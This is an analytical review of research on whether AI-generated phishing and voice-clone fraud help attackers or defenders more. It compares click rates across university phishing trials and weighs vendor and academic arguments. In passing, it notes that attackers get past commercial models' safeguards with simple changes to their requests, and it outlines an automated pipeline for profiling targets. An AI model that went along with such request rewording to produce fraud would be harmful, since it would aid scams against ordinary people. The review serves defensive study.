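# Does AI-driven social engineering favor attackers or defenders? The measured evidence

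## How an attack succeeds, and what it means to favor one side

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving up information, money or access. Examples include tricking a receptionist into revealing a door code and emailing ten thousand people a fake bank notice. Much online crime depends on it. Americans reported $20.9 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2025, and cyber-enabled fraud made up about 85% of that, according to Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026).

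Attackers and defenders both now use artificial intelligence. Attackers can use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write tailored messages for a few cents each, and speech software to imitate a particular person's voice. Defenders use the same kind of model to read incoming mail and flag fraudulent messages. Researchers disagree about which side has gained more, partly because they measure different things.

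### The main forms

In phishing, the best-known form of social engineering, the attacker sends a message that seems to come from a trustworthy sender and asks the recipient to click a link, hand over a password or send money. Generic phishing sends the same message to many people, such as an email telling everyone at a company that their password expires today, with a link to a fake login page. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one recipient. *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) gives the example of the North Korean hackers who gained access to Sony's data in 2014 by spear phishing its executives.

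Tailoring a message used to take a person's time, so attackers had to choose between "cheap and ineffective or expensive and effective", as Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath put it in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024). Hazell notes that an attacker who must spend time on each target goes after the few people with the most money or power.

Vishing is phishing by phone call. For example, a caller says he works in the bank's fraud department and asks the customer to read out the code that has just arrived by text. The caller may also use a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like a specific person. AARP, the American association for older people, describes "family in distress" calls, in which the voice sounds like a relative in trouble. Companies get such calls too. Scammers used a cloned voice and a fake WhatsApp message to move €95 million out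 of an Italian private bank, according to TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message*. The bank's chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer, Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*.

Other frauds run for weeks or months. In a romance scam, someone the victim met on a dating site makes excuses not to meet in person and eventually asks for money for a hospital bill. In an investment scam, the victim puts savings into a cryptocurrency platform that displays large gains but never pays out.

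In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to get a company to pay the wrong account. A typical case is an email from a builder's "accounts department" announcing new bank details just before a bill falls due. Despite the name, these frauds can also happen by phone. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* that US prosecutors have charged three people over a $129 million scheme that impersonated chief executives and lawyers. The charges are unproven, and lawyers for one of the three deny them. Heaton (2026) sketches a phone version in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, where a fake voice posing as the boss calls accounts about a confidential deal, and ten minutes later another posing as the lawyer calls with the bank details.

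### From message to money

All these frauds have to get through a series of stages before anyone profits. For an email attack, call the number of messages sent N. Then:

- d is the share of those messages that reach an inbox
- c is the share of delivered messages whose recipient clicks
- g is the share of clickers who go on to give up credentials or money
- k is the average amount the criminal finally keeps from each of those victims

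The expected yield is the product of these, less what the attack cost:

yield = N × d × c × g × k − costs

The costs include setting up (a fake website, say), sending each message, and the time the criminal spends on each person who responds.

The click rate is the share of recipients who open the link. Some studies divide clicks by messages sent and others by messages delivered, so a click rate is hard to interpret without knowing which. The compliance rate is the share of people who do what the attacker asks beyond clicking, such as entering a password or transferring money. Phone scams have no link to click, so the compliance rate is the relevant measure for them.

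*Phishing attacks*, guidance for employers from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), follows one real campaign from stage to stage. A financial company with about 4,000 staff received 1,800 emails carrying malicious software disguised as an urgent invoice. A filter stopped 1,750. Of the 50 that arrived, staff clicked on 14. The software failed to run properly on 13 of those machines because they were up to date. It installed itself on the other machine, but the company's monitoring blocked its attempt to contact its operator, staff cleaned the machine within hours, and the criminals got nothing. Staff had clicked on 28% of the delivered messages, or 0.8% of those sent.

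An attack's overall success rate is the product of the rates at each stage, so a gain at one stage can cancel a loss at another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-written emails raise clicks from 4% to 10% of delivered messages, while better filters cut delivery from 50% to 20%. Out of 1,000 messages sent, the attacker used to land 500 and get 20 clicks. Now he lands 200 and still gets 20 clicks. Someone who studied only the recipients would correctly report that delivered emails had become two and a half times as effective at getting clicks, and someone who studied only the filter that it let through 60% fewer messages.

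Stricter filters could block more attacks, but they would also block more legitimate mail, such as a customer's order. How strict a filter can be therefore depends on its false positive rate, the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly flags.

Evidence on the later stages is thinner. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gathered some for *Sunrise to Sunset* by working with a large financial company that phishers often impersonate. Many fake pages load images or scripts from the real company's servers, so the company can see who is visiting the fakes. Over a year from October 2018, the researchers recorded 4.8 million victims visiting phishing pages. At least 7.42% of visitors entered their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. The average attack lasted 21 hours from first victim to last. Anti-phishing services took about nine hours from the first visit to detect it, and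 browser warnings took another seven hours to reach full effect.

Drills give a much higher figure for the step after the click. Palmer (2020), in *Crave the Data*, analyzed 1,300 test campaigns covering more than 360,000 people and found that about half of those who clicked also supplied credentials. The two figures measure different things. Palmer counted passwords typed into a fake page, while Oest and colleagues counted only cases where a thief then used the password, and they call their figure a minimum.

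The last stage, keeping the money, may be the hardest. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, point out that a customer can always disown a transfer made with a stolen password. The thief therefore needs a "mule", someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money onward irreversibly. When the first transfer is reversed, the mule bears the loss. *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) argues that recruiting mules is the bottleneck, which would explain why stolen credentials sell so cheaply. If that still holds, doubling the supply of stolen passwords would add little to criminals' income.

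It probably holds less well for fraud when victims send the money themselves, since they can't disown the payment as easily, or when they pay in cryptocurrency. About 181,600 of the roughly one million complaints in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) involved cryptocurrency.

### Three measures of advantage

Saying that AI "favors" attackers can mean at least three things. It can mean that AI raises success per attempt, the share of messages or calls that end with the target giving something up. It can also mean that AI lowers cost per success, the amount the attacker spends for each such victim, or that it raises total harm, the amount all victims together lose over a period.

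These can move in opposite directions. In the invented case below, a gang first writes tailored emails by hand, then switches to a language model whose emails are less convincing but nearly free. In the last column, banks learn to recover 80% of each payment.

| | By hand | With AI | With AI and bank recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Success per attempt | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
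| Victims | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Cost per email | $5 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Cost per success | $500 | $50 | $50 |
| Final loss per victim | $1,000 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Total harm | $10,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |

From the first column to the second, success per attempt falls by four fifths, which favors defenders, but cost per success falls by nine tenths and total harm quadruples. In the third column, each success still costs the gang only $50, and its profit is $6,000, compared with $5,000 when it wrote emails by hand. Yet victims lose less than they did then, so the gang can be better off without the public being worse off.

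Real scammers sometimes deliberately accept a lower success rate per attempt. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that attackers also have false positives, people they pursue who never pay. Every reply to the first email takes the scammer time, so an absurd story is useful because it puts off everyone except the most gullible. Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam* quotes Herley's point that a more plausible email would bring in more replies, including more from people who might pay, and still earn less. The argument depends on replies taking time to handle, so much of the reason for the absurd story disappears if software can carry on the conversation.

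The FBI's figures also show that the most frequently reported crimes are not always the costliest. Phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) drew the most complaints of any category in 2025, 191,561 according to Security Point Break, but they are not among the FBI's ten costliest crime types, the last of which cost victims $282 million. Investment fraud drew 72,984 complaints and cost $8.65 billion, nearly $120,000 per complaint. Part of this difference may be due to how crimes are categorized, since a victim may report a fraud that began with a phishing email under another category. Still, a technology that made investment scammers slightly more persuasive might do more total harm than one that doubled the number of phishing emails.

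### What a phishing experiment measures

Much of the evidence on AI and phishing comes from experiments with the same basic design. Researchers, or an employer's security team, write several kinds of email, usually assign recipients to them at random, and include a harmless link that records who clicks it. This design is good for comparing emails. If one version gets twice as many clicks as another from similar people in the same week, the wording or tailoring is probably the reason. The experiment estimates c in the formula, but not most of the other terms.

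A click does not always lead to a loss, as the NCSC's 14 clickers show. Security software that checks links and blocks automatic downloads often prevents a click alone from compromising a machine, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026). Nobody seems to have a good figure for how often a click earns an attacker money. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found no credible source for one when they estimated phishing profits in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, so they used sales conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9%.

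Most experiments also bypass the filter, usually by allowlisting the sender, which means telling the mail system to let its messages through. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) did this at a German university. Allowlisting is sensible for studying people, because researchers can't learn how someone responds to an email that was blocked. But it sets delivery close to 100%, whereas in the NCSC's case under 3% of the emails got through.

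What participants know beforehand can also affect click rates. The staff in the trial by Czybik and colleagues had received a notice about phishing training a week before the first test email, which probably made them warier than usual. The volunteers recruited by Heiding and colleagues had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they expected messages from strangers, which may well have pushed clicks up. Differences like these help explain why click rates range from under 4% to over 50% across studies. Comparing two emails within one experiment is much safer than comparing the headline rates of two experiments.

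Ethical concerns also limit how studies are designed. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked participants to rate how suspicious emails tailored to other people looked, because the researchers judged it too problematic to test the emails on the people they were tailored to. These ratings are a less direct measure of behavior than clicks, since people asked to judge an email pay it more attention than they would on a busy morning.

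Click counts also leave out what the other recipients do. The NCSC advises employers to track how many people report a phishing email as well as how many fall for it. The financial company first learned that the campaign had got past the filter from 25 staff reports. An email that fools 10% of readers but is reported within minutes may do less damage than one that fools 5% and is never reported.

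## Three views of who gains

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI's abilities and risks, leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cyberattacks generally, because many of the same abilities serve both. People who write about social engineering are more willing to take a position. Some think attackers gain most, others think defenders can keep pace or even pull ahead, and a third group thinks AI changes the form and number of attacks more than it changes who wins. These groups overlap, and some of the best evidence for each view comes from people who hold a different one.

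### Attackers gain

Czybik and colleagues argue that language models let attackers send messages that are both cheap and effective. In their university trial, automatic tailoring cost about three cents an email, and the tailored emails drew nearly three times as many clicks per email as generic phishing. They call this "a middle ground between indiscriminate broadcast attacks and highly sophisticated compromises". The emails aren't as good as ones an intelligence service might spend weeks preparing. But at that price a criminal can write to everyone in a large organization, and often only one person needs to fall for it.

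They also expect the problem to grow. Tailored emails that the researchers wrote by hand still beat the automated ones, so the automated emails have room to improve. The researchers also used only small models that an attacker could run on his own hardware. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing* (2026), a press release from the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, has a section headed "Protective measures are not keeping up".

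Heiding and colleagues argued in their 2024 article that AI gives attackers an "asymmetrical advantage" because people can't learn to resist convincing messages fast enough. They wrote that AI benefits both sides in tasks such as spotting malicious network traffic, but "the human brain cannot be patched or updated as easily" as software. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every customer, while an employer has to teach each new employee about phishing and teach them again when they forget. Heiding and colleagues expected phishing to increase sharply in both quantity and quality.

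Czybik and colleagues doubt that filters can catch these messages from their wording alone. A fraudulent email about a real project, in a colleague's usual tone, may contain nothing that a genuine one wouldn't. They report that the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 of their emails.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, give several reasons why attackers would benefit more from AI than defenders, who can also use it. Automation raises attackers' profits directly. They can test and refine messages on many people quickly, and simple changes to their requests get them past the safeguards on commercial models. But an organization that wants an AI filter needs infrastructure, new policies and users who trust it.

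This claim is weaker than the one in the 2024 article. They write that these conditions "may favor attackers in the near term" and that AI "neither dooms nor saves cybersecurity". Their own tests give some reason for this caution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, reached 97% accuracy on a set of 381 emails without flagging a legitimate one, although only 18 of the emails were legitimate.

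The delay they describe is probably longest for organizations that install their own defenses. A business that uses a large email provider usually gets that provider's filter too, and the provider can improve it for every customer at once.

### Defenders keep pace

Much of the public case for this view comes from companies that sell defenses. Microsoft, which hosts business email and sells security software, described blocking a campaign to steal credentials in *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing campaign* (2025). The attackers had disguised a file's purpose with code that a language model had probably written. Microsoft's AI assistant for security analysts, Security Copilot, flagged the code as too complex, wordy and impractical for a person to have written from scratch, so the attackers' use of AI gave Microsoft something extra to look for. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sniffs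 Out AI-Based Phishing Campaign Using Its AI-Based Tools* (2025) lists other signs, including overly descriptive names and generic comments.

Microsoft also argues more broadly that its filters examine much more than prose. Other signals include how the sender's domain behaves, where links redirect, and unusual delivery patterns such as self-addressed emails, according to SecurityBrief UK. AI "does not fundamentally change the core artifacts that security systems rely on", the company wrote. An attacker who uses a model to write 5,000 different emails still has to send them from somewhere and link them to something. A provider that handles mail for many of the recipients can see what the emails have in common.

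Czybik and colleagues partly agree. They say a filter could have caught their own campaign by its sender names once someone had noticed the pattern, but they add that attackers can keep changing such details.

Microsoft's example is weak evidence for its broader argument. It concerns one campaign, which Microsoft caught, and a company can't write about the campaigns it missed. The AI had also written code, so readers can learn little from the case about a well-written email with no file attached.

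OpenAI can see how both scammers and the people they target use ChatGPT. In *Scam operations* (2025), it estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams, and says it sees millions of these checks a month. The company investigated fraud networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and for every operation it described, it had seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for people who asked. OpenAI also bans the scammers' accounts and has exchanged information about them with Meta, which owns WhatsApp.

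OpenAI has a stake in that three-to-one comparison, and even an exact count wouldn't show which side had gained more. A scammer can use one request to produce a message that goes to thousands of people, while a check usually protects one person, who was already suspicious enough to ask. The estimate also covers only ChatGPT, and Czybik and colleagues assumed that an attacker would avoid online services like it to keep the attack secret.

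Defenders could also borrow the attackers' methods. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that profiles people from public information, and they have so far only proposed using such profiles for protection. People could use their own profiles to find and delete online details that help attackers but not themselves. A spam filter could adapt to the kinds of persuasion that work best on a particular user.

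*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a more general argument for defenders. They argue that powerful AI tools often shift the balance towards defenders, who can use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them. Their main example is software testing. This example carries over poorly to social engineering, because an employer can run a drill to find out which employees click but can't fix that weakness with a patch, as it could with software.

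### AI changes the attacks more than the balance

On phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on existing defenses than on new AI tools. "Phishing emails are just regular emails!" they write in an earlier essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. An email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, and the best defenses work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Scanners look for suspicious patterns, browsers block known malicious sites, and operating systems prevent unauthorized access. Security experts developed these protections over decades against human attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor want them strengthened for AI-enabled attacks, but say that "the fundamental approach remains valid".

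They argue this mainly to show that AI companies can't solve the problem by training models to refuse, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it is for marketing or fraud. That is a good reason to put the defenses elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that the existing defenses are strong enough.

The argument also fits some frauds better than others. When the chairman of the Italian bank thought he was talking to a lawyer, the danger was the conversation, which a browser can't block. An email announcing a supplier's new bank details may contain nothing more suspicious than an account number.

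Martin Shelton's advice covers those cases better. Shelton works on digital security at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a nonprofit that trains journalists. In *Ask a security trainer* (2026), he accepts that AI now plays a part in a significant proportion of phishing attacks and can make them more effective, but writes that "the core defenses against email phishing still apply". He gives an example in *Report examines scams on the rise*. Scammers often text the foundation's staff, posing as its executive director and urgently asking them to buy something. Shelton recommends checking with the director on the team's own chat system. This works however convincing the imitation is, provided that the person remembers to do it.

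Other defenses rely less on people's memory. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online threats, argues that no sign-in method is fundamentally phishing-resistant if users have to decide which credential to give to which website. A password manager protects users better because it checks which site they are visiting, however convincing the email was, but they can often override it. Townsend (2026) reports in *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* that criminals adapt to account controls.

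Verizon, a phone company that also sells security services, examined actual breaches for its 2025 report. It found that AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled in a year while the rate of successful phishing breaches stayed stable, according to CIO Dive. Chris Novak, a Verizon vice president, said that AI's impact on breach outcomes "remains limited". Verizon's data come from security incidents at organizations, so they provide little evidence about scams against individuals, such as romance scams.

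OpenAI's investigators likewise found scammers fitting AI into their existing methods, mostly to translate, write messages and create social media content. Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that it had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", Scripps News reported. This is good evidence that the scams are familiar, but weaker evidence about whether attackers or defenders gain more, because efficiency is what worries Czybik and Heiding. A scam center can reach many more victims by using the same script in ten more languages, without any new capability.

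Narayanan and Kapoor also think that keeping the balance between attackers and defenders takes deliberate effort. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), which is mostly about hacking and biological risks, they accept that attackers can use a new tool without waiting for organizations to adopt it. The first internet worms, programs that spread on their own between computers, upset the balance completely for a time. Defenders recovered through better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and faster repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could upset the balance again and put schools, hospitals and small government agencies at real risk. They want public investment in their defenses.

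### Where they disagree

The three views differ mainly on six points. The writers rarely state their expectations as testable predictions, so most of the entries below are inferred from their reasoning.

| | Attackers gain | Defenders keep pace | The balance changes little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per message | AI-tailored messages beat generic ones and come to match skilled human work | They may persuade more readers, but filters let fewer through | They get more clicks, but few more breaches |
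| Cost and reach | Tailored fraud spreads to people who were never worth the effort | Volume grows, but big campaigns are easier to spot and checking gets cheaper too | Criminals run familiar scams faster and in more languages |
| Voice | Cloned voices fool people who have learned to distrust email | Phone companies and banks use AI to screen calls | Calling back on a known number works however good the clone is |
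| Detection | Filters miss well-written, tailored messages | AI filters catch most of them with few false positives | Checks on senders, links and attachments work about as well as before |
| Defenses that don't rely on detection | They limit the damage, but many organizations adopt them too late | They back up detection | They stop AI-assisted attacks about as well as older ones |
| Real losses | Losses rise as criminals adopt AI | Losses may rise at first, then level off or fall as AI defenses spread | Losses follow earlier trends, with no clear break |

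Success per message may be the least useful of these for deciding between the views, though it is the easiest to measure in experiments. Higher click rates for AI-written emails would be consistent with every view, because Shelton already accepts that AI can make phishing more effective, and Microsoft's argument is mostly about what happens before a message arrives.

Defenses that don't rely on detection are less disputed than the table might suggest. Czybik and colleagues call technical controls "the most reliable and scalable protection" and recommend measures such as limiting what each account can reach, so that one stolen password does less damage. They differ from Narayanan and Kapoor mainly in how much they think AI has added to the danger, so both would welcome a trial showing that such controls work.

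Voice scams are harder for everyone to stop, because browser warnings and link scanners don't work on phone calls and the calls don't pass through a mail provider. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that fake texts and calls succeed 40% more often than email phishing. That figure combines texts and calls and doesn't isolate cloned voices, so it shows that the phone is a promising channel for attackers but not how much AI has added.

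Losses are the most direct measure of who gains, but people can explain away most results. A rise might come from something other than AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that an apparent increase in cyberattacks in general could also reflect better detection. A flat trend might mean that the damage hasn't arrived yet. Mimecast, which sells email security, makes this argument about Verizon's 2026 report. By Mimecast's account, Verizon again found no measurable increase in phishing success, but Mimecast calls this "a lag indicator" and insists that attackers' gain from AI is real. A lag is plausible for a year or two, but less so with each further year in which criminals use more AI and phishing succeeds no more often.

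## Do AI-written emails fool more people?

AI-written phishing emails fool more people than ordinary spam does, but it is much less clear whether they fool more people than emails by skilled human writers. In experiments so far, they have mostly fooled about as many people as human-written emails, or fewer, depending on the model and how hard the human tried.

Many of the published comparisons also test a tailored email written by an AI against a generic one written by a person, so a higher click rate could come from the AI's writing or from the tailoring. Separating the two effects reduces some of the more dramatic figures.

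### Two small trials with volunteers

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 112 people. The researchers recruited them through flyers and mailing lists at a university, promised each a $5 gift card, and sent everyone a Starbucks-themed email. The control group got an existing phishing email, and 19–28% clicked. GPT-4's email drew clicks from 30–44%. An email the researchers wrote by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for deceptive writing, drew clicks from 69–79%. When they combined GPT-4 with those rules, 43–81% clicked.

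Heiding and colleagues' 2024 article gives single figures of 37% for GPT-4 and 74% for the handmade email, the midpoints of those ranges. A person with a good method therefore did about twice as well as GPT-4. But each group had only about 28 people, and everyone in a group got the same email. GPT-4's email also left out the university's name, which the researchers had wanted it to include, so another draft might have done better.

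The same team then built a tool that tailors each email automatically, and tested it on 101 new volunteers. Heiding and colleagues again recruited around universities with a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Each volunteer stated an affiliation and a field of work, which gave the tool a good start in finding the right person online. The researchers then assigned people at random to four groups:

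- The control group got a real spam email about a research workshop, which the researchers had toned down until mail programs accepted it.
- The "human expert" group got an email that the researchers wrote themselves, in which a supposed senior academic offered places on a research project.
- The AI group got individually tailored emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from what the tool had found.
- The last group got the same kind of AI email, but the researchers could correct it first.

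| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The paper states the count for the expert group, and the other counts are calculated from its percentages. The confidence intervals give the approximate range of true click rates compatible with the results from such a small sample.

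The AI emails clearly drew more clicks than the spam, by at least 17 percentage points even on a cautious reading of the data. Their tie with the human experts' emails is much less certain, because the data would also fit a true gap of about 25 points in either direction. A study would need nearly 400 people per group to distinguish a 54% click rate from a 44% one with reasonable reliability, and these groups had about 25.

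The comparison was also uneven because the AI wrote a separate email for each person, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. Heiding and colleagues say the single email worked because everyone was a student or researcher, and that it probably wouldn't work on a more varied audience. In the trial, individually tailored AI emails did about as well as one well-aimed human email, but the AI wasn't tested against a person who researched every target.

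A mistake in the expert emails makes their 54% click rate even less certain. In 11 of the 24 emails, the link extended past the intended words to the end of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. The researchers think this difference may be noise, and with numbers this small it may well be. But if the link had been right every time, the study might have reported that AI beat the experts.

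Human corrections made no visible difference. The researchers changed 48% of the emails in the human-corrected group, usually by only a word or two. Across both AI groups, they judged that 71% of the emails needed no changes, compared with 25% in 2023. The 2023 grades are all multiples of 25%, so they probably rest on very few emails.

The volunteers' explanations suggest that the AI emails worked because they were tailored to the recipient. In the two AI groups, about 40% of those who gave an explanation said the personal content had made them trust the message, compared with about 20% of the expert group and nobody in the control group.

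### A trial on a whole university's staff

The German trial by Czybik and colleagues, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, was far larger. It covered 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. They had not volunteered, because the researchers built the experiment into one of the university's compulsory phishing drills.

Czybik and colleagues gave their system only each person's email address. The system searched the web for the address, used language models to condense the results into a short profile, and then had a model write an email to fit the profile, from one of several invented senders. The emails were mostly about academic life, such as conference invitations and offers to collaborate. The search found information on 4,010 people. The other 3,731 had no public information to tailor an email to, so they could only get generic phishing emails.

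One generic email, written by a human, asked people to reset their password for the university's file-sharing service. The other, written by GPT-4o, invited them to a survey about internal communication. A senior researcher also wrote tailored emails by hand to 100 randomly chosen people with public profiles. The researcher had the same kind of information as the AI and could spend at most five minutes on research and two on writing.

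The published click rates for tailored emails are 10.0% for those written by AI and 24.2% for those written by humans. The rates for generic emails are 3.7% for the one written by AI and 4.1% for the one written by a human.

The result for the hand-written emails is the most informative of these for comparing AI with people. Both the AI and the person tailored their emails using public web pages, and recipients were assigned at random. The hand-written emails succeeded at more than twice the rate of the AI's. Only 99 of the hand-written emails arrived, but even the low end of the confidence interval for their success rate, about 17%, is well above the AI's rate.

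The AI was at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers used only small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few consenting people, but they didn't measure whether those profiles led to more clicks. The experiment shows that a skilled person with seven minutes could beat a small model from early 2025 or before, but not whether the same person would beat a leading model of late 2026.

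### Does tailoring triple the clicks?

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring "almost triples the click rate compared to generic phishing". The fairest comparison of the counts in their appendix gives a smaller effect.

The 10.0% click rate for the tailored AI emails is 330 clicks divided by 3,310 emails sent, while the generic rates are based on emails delivered. This mistake weakens the researchers' claim, because 10.4% of the 3,177 tailored AI emails delivered drew a click.

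The reported multiple of 2.74 seems to include the hand-written emails. All tailored emails, whether written by AI or by hand, drew 354 clicks from 3,276 deliveries (10.8%). All generic emails drew 144 from 3,653 (3.9%). The ratio of the unrounded rates is 2.74. Counting only the AI's tailored emails lowers it slightly, to 2.6.

A bigger problem is that everyone who received a tailored email had a public profile, whereas 85% of the people who received a generic one had none. People who don't appear on the university's web pages may read less email or hold different jobs, and some of their accounts may be inactive. About a fifth of the AI's generic emails to this group never arrived, compared with 4% of its tailored emails, so some of the generic emails that did arrive probably went to accounts that nobody was reading.

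The researchers had foreseen this. They sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have profiles, half of them written by AI and half by a person. That allows a comparison within the same population:

| People with a public profile | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by AI | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, by a person | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Tailored, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
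| Tailored, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Tailored AI emails drew about 1.5 times as many clicks as the generic AI-written email and 2.1 times as many as the generic human-written one. Against the two generic emails combined, the ratio is 1.8. These estimates are very uncertain because the generic emails drew only 32 clicks in this population. The 95% confidence interval for the combined ratio runs from about 1.2 to 2.5. For the generic AI-written email alone, the interval starts just below 1, so it includes the possibility that tailoring had no effect.

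Tailoring probably does help, then, but "almost doubles" describes this trial better than "almost triples".

Even that figure depends on which two generic emails the researchers chose, because an email's subject can greatly affect how many people click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, describes one that sent eight versions of a phishing email to 7,225 undergraduates. The average click rate was 13.3%, but a threat about course registration drew 37.3%, nearly triple the average and as large an increase as AI tailoring reportedly produced at Braunschweig.

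The Braunschweig password email was probably a weak baseline. The researchers modeled it on emails from the university's earlier drills, so staff had seen the trick before. Two such drills in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, compared with 4.1% in the experiment. The researchers suggest the rate may have fallen because staff learned from the drills or because more people were on vacation. The click rate for the tailored AI emails was only 1.5 to 2 times the rates in the 2024 drills.

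This weakness affects the tailored emails less. Thousands of different messages went out, so one unusually good or bad draft couldn't decide the result, whereas each generic rate describes a single email.

### Generic emails by AI and by people

Untailored emails written by AI and by humans fool people at about the same rate. At Braunschweig, the AI's generic email did slightly better than the human's among people with a public profile and slightly worse among people without one (3.2% against 4.0%). The two emails used different stories, so such small differences are weak evidence of who wrote better.

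*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) controlled the emails' cover stories much more tightly. The study tested the emails on 9,129 employees of a large American university, in cooperation with its security team. Lateral phishing means phishing from a hijacked account inside the organization, so the emails appeared to come from within the university and skipped its filters. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote an email for the same three situations: a supervisor's request for information about professional development, an offer of glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse, and a job offer from an unfamiliar colleague.

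Bethany and colleagues found that GPT-4's emails were about as effective overall as the professional's. The two performed comparably when the email appeared to come from a supervisor, but GPT-4 did significantly better when the email was about the eclipse.

The researchers also lightly edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalization and urgency. This makes the trial a good test of prose, but it doesn't test the choice of story and timing, which is much of a con artist's skill, because the researchers had fixed both. The trial shows that GPT-4 could write up someone else's idea for a phishing email as well as a professional writer could.

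The writing itself may not be able to contribute much more than that. The researchers asked 34 employees why they had typed data into the fake page, and the main factors were who the sender was, how relevant the email seemed and how urgent it felt. A merely competent writer can supply all three. AI removes the spelling mistakes and clumsy phrasing that used to give some attackers away, which helps scammers who write poorly much more than those who write well.

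Weinz and colleagues ran another large trial in 2025, which covered 36,699 people in organizations of different sizes, according to a summary by Czybik and colleagues. More than 30% of recipients clicked on AI-written emails in some cases, particularly at smaller companies, and the emails sometimes beat traditional phishing. The high rates deserve some caution, since a few clicks at a small company can produce a large percentage. The mixed outcome is consistent with the other results, because with only one or two emails from each writer, either writer's emails can get more clicks in a given trial.

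### When personal detail helps and when it hurts

At Braunschweig, tailored emails were least effective on the people with the longest AI-compiled profiles, although more information about a target should help if tailoring works. Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public profiles into three equal groups by the length of the profile that the AI had compiled. Tailored emails drew clicks from 12.7% of people with short profiles, 12.1% of those with medium ones and 6.3% of those with long ones.

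People with long profiles weren't noticeably warier of phishing in general, as they might be if those with a large online presence were senior academics who get dubious conference invitations every day. Generic emails, counting the AI's and the human's together, drew clicks from 5.5% of people with short profiles, 6.6% with medium ones and 5.5% with long ones. This is a rough check, because there were only 10 to 12 clicks in each group.

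These figures also suggest that the benefit of tailoring came mainly from people with short or medium profiles, among whom tailored AI emails did about twice as well as generic ones. Among people with long profiles, tailoring made almost no difference (6.3% against 5.5%).

The researchers attribute this to the models, which stuck to the facts and wrote short, focused emails when a profile contained little information, but paraphrased more and strayed from the subject when it contained a lot. Their measurements support this only weakly. The typical share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others. People with long profiles may also resist invitations in particular, because they get so many real ones. Generic emails about passwords and surveys wouldn't reveal that.

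If the researchers are right, the weakness may not last, because larger models are much better than a 14-billion-parameter model at tasks like picking the one relevant fact out of a long biography.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of detail more directly. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for facts about their jobs, and GPT-4o used the answers to write eight phishing emails to each of them. Two emails mentioned only the workplace. Two added the person's name and job title, two more added their responsibilities, and the last two also included a coworker and a shared project. The participants knew all the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

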